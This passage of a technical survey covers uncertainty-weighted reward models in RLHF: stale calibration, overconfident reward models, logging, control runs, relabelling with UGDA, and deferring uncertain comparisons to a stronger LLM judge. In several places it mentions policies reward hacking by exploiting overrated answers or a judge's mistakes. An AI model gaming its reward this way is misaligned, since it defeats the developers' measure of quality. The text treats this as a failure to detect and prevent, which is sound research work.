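A calibration test measures calibration only on the answers used in the test. Razin and colleagues measured how much the choice of answers affects accuracy. A reward model trained on preference pairs from an existing dataset ranked 76.2% of that dataset's pairs correctly, but only 58.7% of pairs written by the starting policy. This gap existed before reinforcement learning had changed the policy. A reward model trained on the policy's own answers ranked 63.0% of the dataset's pairs and 66.0% of the policy's pairs correctly. Reward models that did well on the dataset but badly on the policy's answers trained the policy poorly and tended to cause reward hacking.

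Qiao and colleagues found a similar gap for process reward models. The models' errors were centred on zero for held-out problems from the training source, MathV360K, but were substantially larger for geometry problems from another source. The same language model completed the solutions in both tests, so a change of language model cannot explain the difference.

Policy training also reacts to the reward model's earlier scores. Afrin and Shihab extend their bound to searches that react this way, but only if the assumption about errors still holds given all the earlier answers and scores. Once the policy finds an answer that the reward model overrates, the assumption fails, because the policy's next answers are likely to be overrated in the same way. Conformal intervals have the same problem, and Pan and colleagues leave recalibrating UARM's intervals during training to future work.

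When calibration goes stale, the ratio of average squared error to average predicted variance rises on the policy's latest answers. With 200 independent labelled answers and roughly normal errors, this ratio has a relative standard error of about 10%, so a rise from 1.0 to 1.3 is unlikely to be due to chance. If answers with higher predicted variance still have larger errors, multiplying every predicted variance by the ratio is enough to correct the calibration. If they don't, the reward model needs training on recent answers, and the gate should stay off until it passes a new test.

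### An overconfident reward model

A reward model can also be too confident about nearly everything. Almost every answer then gets a weight close to 1, and training proceeds as though the updates were unweighted. The harm is greater if the developer requests labels only for uncertain answers, because an overconfident model then never gets the labels that would correct it.

Satici and Roberts ran into this problem with small networks in simulated environments (*Reducing Reward Dependence in RL Through Adaptive Confidence Discounting*, 2025). Their agent learns a model of the reward and uses its predictions when confidence is above 0.25. Otherwise, it queries the true reward. Confidence is based on how concentrated the agent's choice of actions and the predicted reward are.

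In a grid world where the agent collects keys and opens locks, large reward models failed. Satici and Roberts suggest that these models overfitted the early rewards, became too confident and requested too few true rewards. The best combination was a large network for choosing actions and a small reward model. The result shows how overfitting can keep a reward model from getting the data that would correct it, but it isn't an argument against large reward models for language, which learn from far more varied data.

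Even the smaller reward model was overconfident in some settings. In a parking simulation, the agent used only 27,000 true rewards and reached a median score of −9.15, compared with −5.53 for an ordinary agent that used 431,000. Satici and Roberts fixed this by multiplying the confidence by

$$\frac{1}{1+\nu n},$$

where $n$ is the number of steps since the last true reward and $\nu = 1$. Even full confidence drops to 0.25 after three steps without a true reward, so the agent has to request at least one in every four. With this rule it scored −5.51 with 101,000 true rewards.

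For a language model, the equivalent is to label a small random share of answers, regardless of their predicted variance. Those labels also show whether high weights are justified. If the reward model's error is much larger on held-out comparisons than on training comparisons while its predicted variance stays low, it has probably overfitted. Stopping its training earlier, or fitting the variance on data that the score head never used, should help.

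### What to log

Three sets of measurements cover these failures. One possible schedule is to label, at each checkpoint, 200 random answers and the 50 answers with the largest positive weighted advantages, and keep the two samples separate.

- The distribution of weights for each topic, language and reward component: the mean, the share below 0.1, the effective sample size, and the share of total weight divided by the share of prompts.
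- The predicted variance against the squared error on fresh labels, in bins, for both samples.
- The reward model's average score against an independent score, such as human ratings, an answer key or a judge that plays no part in training.

Label noise inflates the squared error. Afrin and Shihab show how two labels per answer can remove this distortion. If $q_1$ and $q_2$ are labels with independent errors, the average of $(r-q_1)(r-q_2)$, after centring each difference, equals the variance of the reward model's own errors, because the labels' errors cancel on average. The labels should come from different kinds of source, such as a program that checks answers and a language-model judge, since two related judges may make the same mistakes.

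*Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) measures the gap between proxy and independent scores by dividing each average score by its absolute value at the start of training, then subtracting one result from the other. It also adds up the positive gaps over the run, which would catch a small gap that persists. In one of the paper's runs, the gap swung to about −3 million, probably because a starting value was close to zero. Dividing by the standard deviation of the starting policy's scores instead would avoid this. The running total grows from noise alone, because negative gaps count as zero and don't cancel positive ones.

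### Three control runs

A failing gate can show up in the logs, but attributing a good result to a working gate requires control runs with the same prompts, reward model and number of steps.

The simplest control weights every answer in a batch by the batch's mean weight. This keeps the average reduction in the reward signal, along with the KL penalty's stronger relative influence, but removes the differences in weight between answers. If the control does as well as the variance-based weights, the predicted variance added nothing beyond a smaller reward signal.

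Another control shuffles the weights among the answers. Shuffling across the batch tests the variance's full contribution. Shuffling within each prompt's group keeps the prompt's average weight, so it tests only whether the gate picks out the right answers to a given prompt. Misplaced weights add noise to the gradient, so a useful gate should beat the constant gate as well as the shuffled one.

The remaining control uses no weights but matches the step size of the gated run. Adam largely cancels a uniform reduction in the gradient, so equal mean weights do not guarantee equal steps. The developer can record how far the parameters move at each step of the gated run and scale the unweighted updates to the same length. Comparing the policies at equal KL distance from the starting policy then shows whether the gate improved the direction of training or only its speed.

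Satici and Roberts ran similar controls in their grid world. Their best method reached a median score of 997 with 116,000 true rewards. Requesting true rewards on a fixed schedule gave 900 with 180,000, and replacing the confidence estimate with random numbers gave 847 with 280,000. The confidence estimate therefore helped, but even without it, the fixed schedule needed fewer true rewards than the ordinary agent's 226,000, though it scored lower.

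Each version needs several runs. If win rates vary between runs with a standard deviation of 4 points, three runs per version can reliably detect only differences of about 9 points or more.

### Using the down-weighted answers

Answers with low weights show where the reward model would benefit from more labels. With a limited labelling budget, a reasonable priority for each answer is $(1-w)|A|$, the part of the advantage that the gate discards. The padded answer, with an advantage of +1.66 and a weight of 0.16, gets a priority of 1.39. An equally uncertain answer with an advantage of 0.1 gets only 0.08, because correcting its weight would hardly change the update.

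Relabelling uses these answers to improve the reward model. In UGDA, the version Sun, Guo and colleagues (2025) describe in *Uncertainty and Influence Aware Reward Model Refinement for Reinforcement Learning*, they train a policy on the mean score of three reward models and save its answers. They keep the half on which the reward models disagree most, and then the half of those that most influence the policy. They measure influence by comparing the answers' gradients with those from validation examples. GPT-4 rates the remaining quarter from 1 to 5. The researchers then fit the reward models to the new ratings and train the policy again.

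The table shows average scores from a 13-billion-parameter gold model. The policy has 7 billion parameters in every case.

| Reward models | Test | PPO | Variance penalty | Retraining on a random quarter | UGDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | Helpfulness | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| 2 billion parameters | Harmlessness | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| 7 billion parameters | Helpfulness | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
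| 7 billion parameters | Harmlessness | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.88 |

The comparison with a random quarter matters most because GPT-4 rated the same number of answers in both cases. Choosing answers to relabel by disagreement and influence, rather than at random, raised the gold score by 0.12 to 0.19. In an ablation, using either criterion alone did worse than using both. UGDA's lead was smaller on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark of difficult requests, where it scored 13.6, compared with 12.9 for the variance penalty and 11.8 for the random quarter.

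UGDA improved the reward model's results on chat and safety but not on reasoning. Sun and colleagues suggest that the selected data contained few reasoning tasks. A selection rule can therefore neglect a topic, as a gate can. Reserving part of the labelling budget for each topic would guard against this.

Sending uncertain comparisons to a stronger judge corrects the current update instead. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, a reward model compares pairs of answers, and pairs whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold go to DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. The table shows the percentage of comparisons decided correctly.

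| Benchmark | Share sent to the judge | Chosen by uncertainty | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | None | 87.3 | 87.3 |
| RewardBench | 9% | 89.2 | 87.5 |
| RewardBench | 43% | 91.6 | 89.1 |
| RewardBench | All | 92.3 | 92.3 |
| RM-Bench | None | 68.0 | 68.0 |
| RM-Bench | 11% | 71.6 | 70.0 |
| RM-Bench | 44% | 81.9 | 77.1 |
| RM-Bench | All | 88.1 | 88.1 |

On RewardBench, sending 43% of the comparisons to the judge gave most of the benefit of sending them all, and took 609 seconds instead of 1,113. The judge took longer on uncertain comparisons than on random ones, which suggests that the uncertain ones were harder.

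The gains from training a policy this way were smaller. An 8-billion-parameter policy won 28.1% of its Arena-Hard comparisons when trained without the judge, 29.8% when the judge decided the most uncertain 18% of comparisons during training, and 28.5% when it decided a similar number chosen at random. On AlpacaEval 2.0, another benchmark of general requests, the length-adjusted win rates were 25.4%, 26.5% and 26.0% respectively. Choosing by uncertainty beat choosing at random on both benchmarks, but the differences are small enough that repeated runs would be needed to confirm them.

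The judge's verdicts can also carry too much weight. The method turns "better" into a probability close to 1, such as 0.99, which corresponds to a reward difference of 4.6 points even if the winning answer is only slightly better. A comparison that a gate would have nearly ignored can then dominate the update, so a developer should limit these differences to the range the reward model produces when it is confident.

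The two approaches work well together. The judge's verdicts improve the current update, and the developer can save them to train the next version of the reward model. The independent score in the logs should come from a different judge, because a policy trained on one judge's verdicts may learn to exploit that judge's mistakes.
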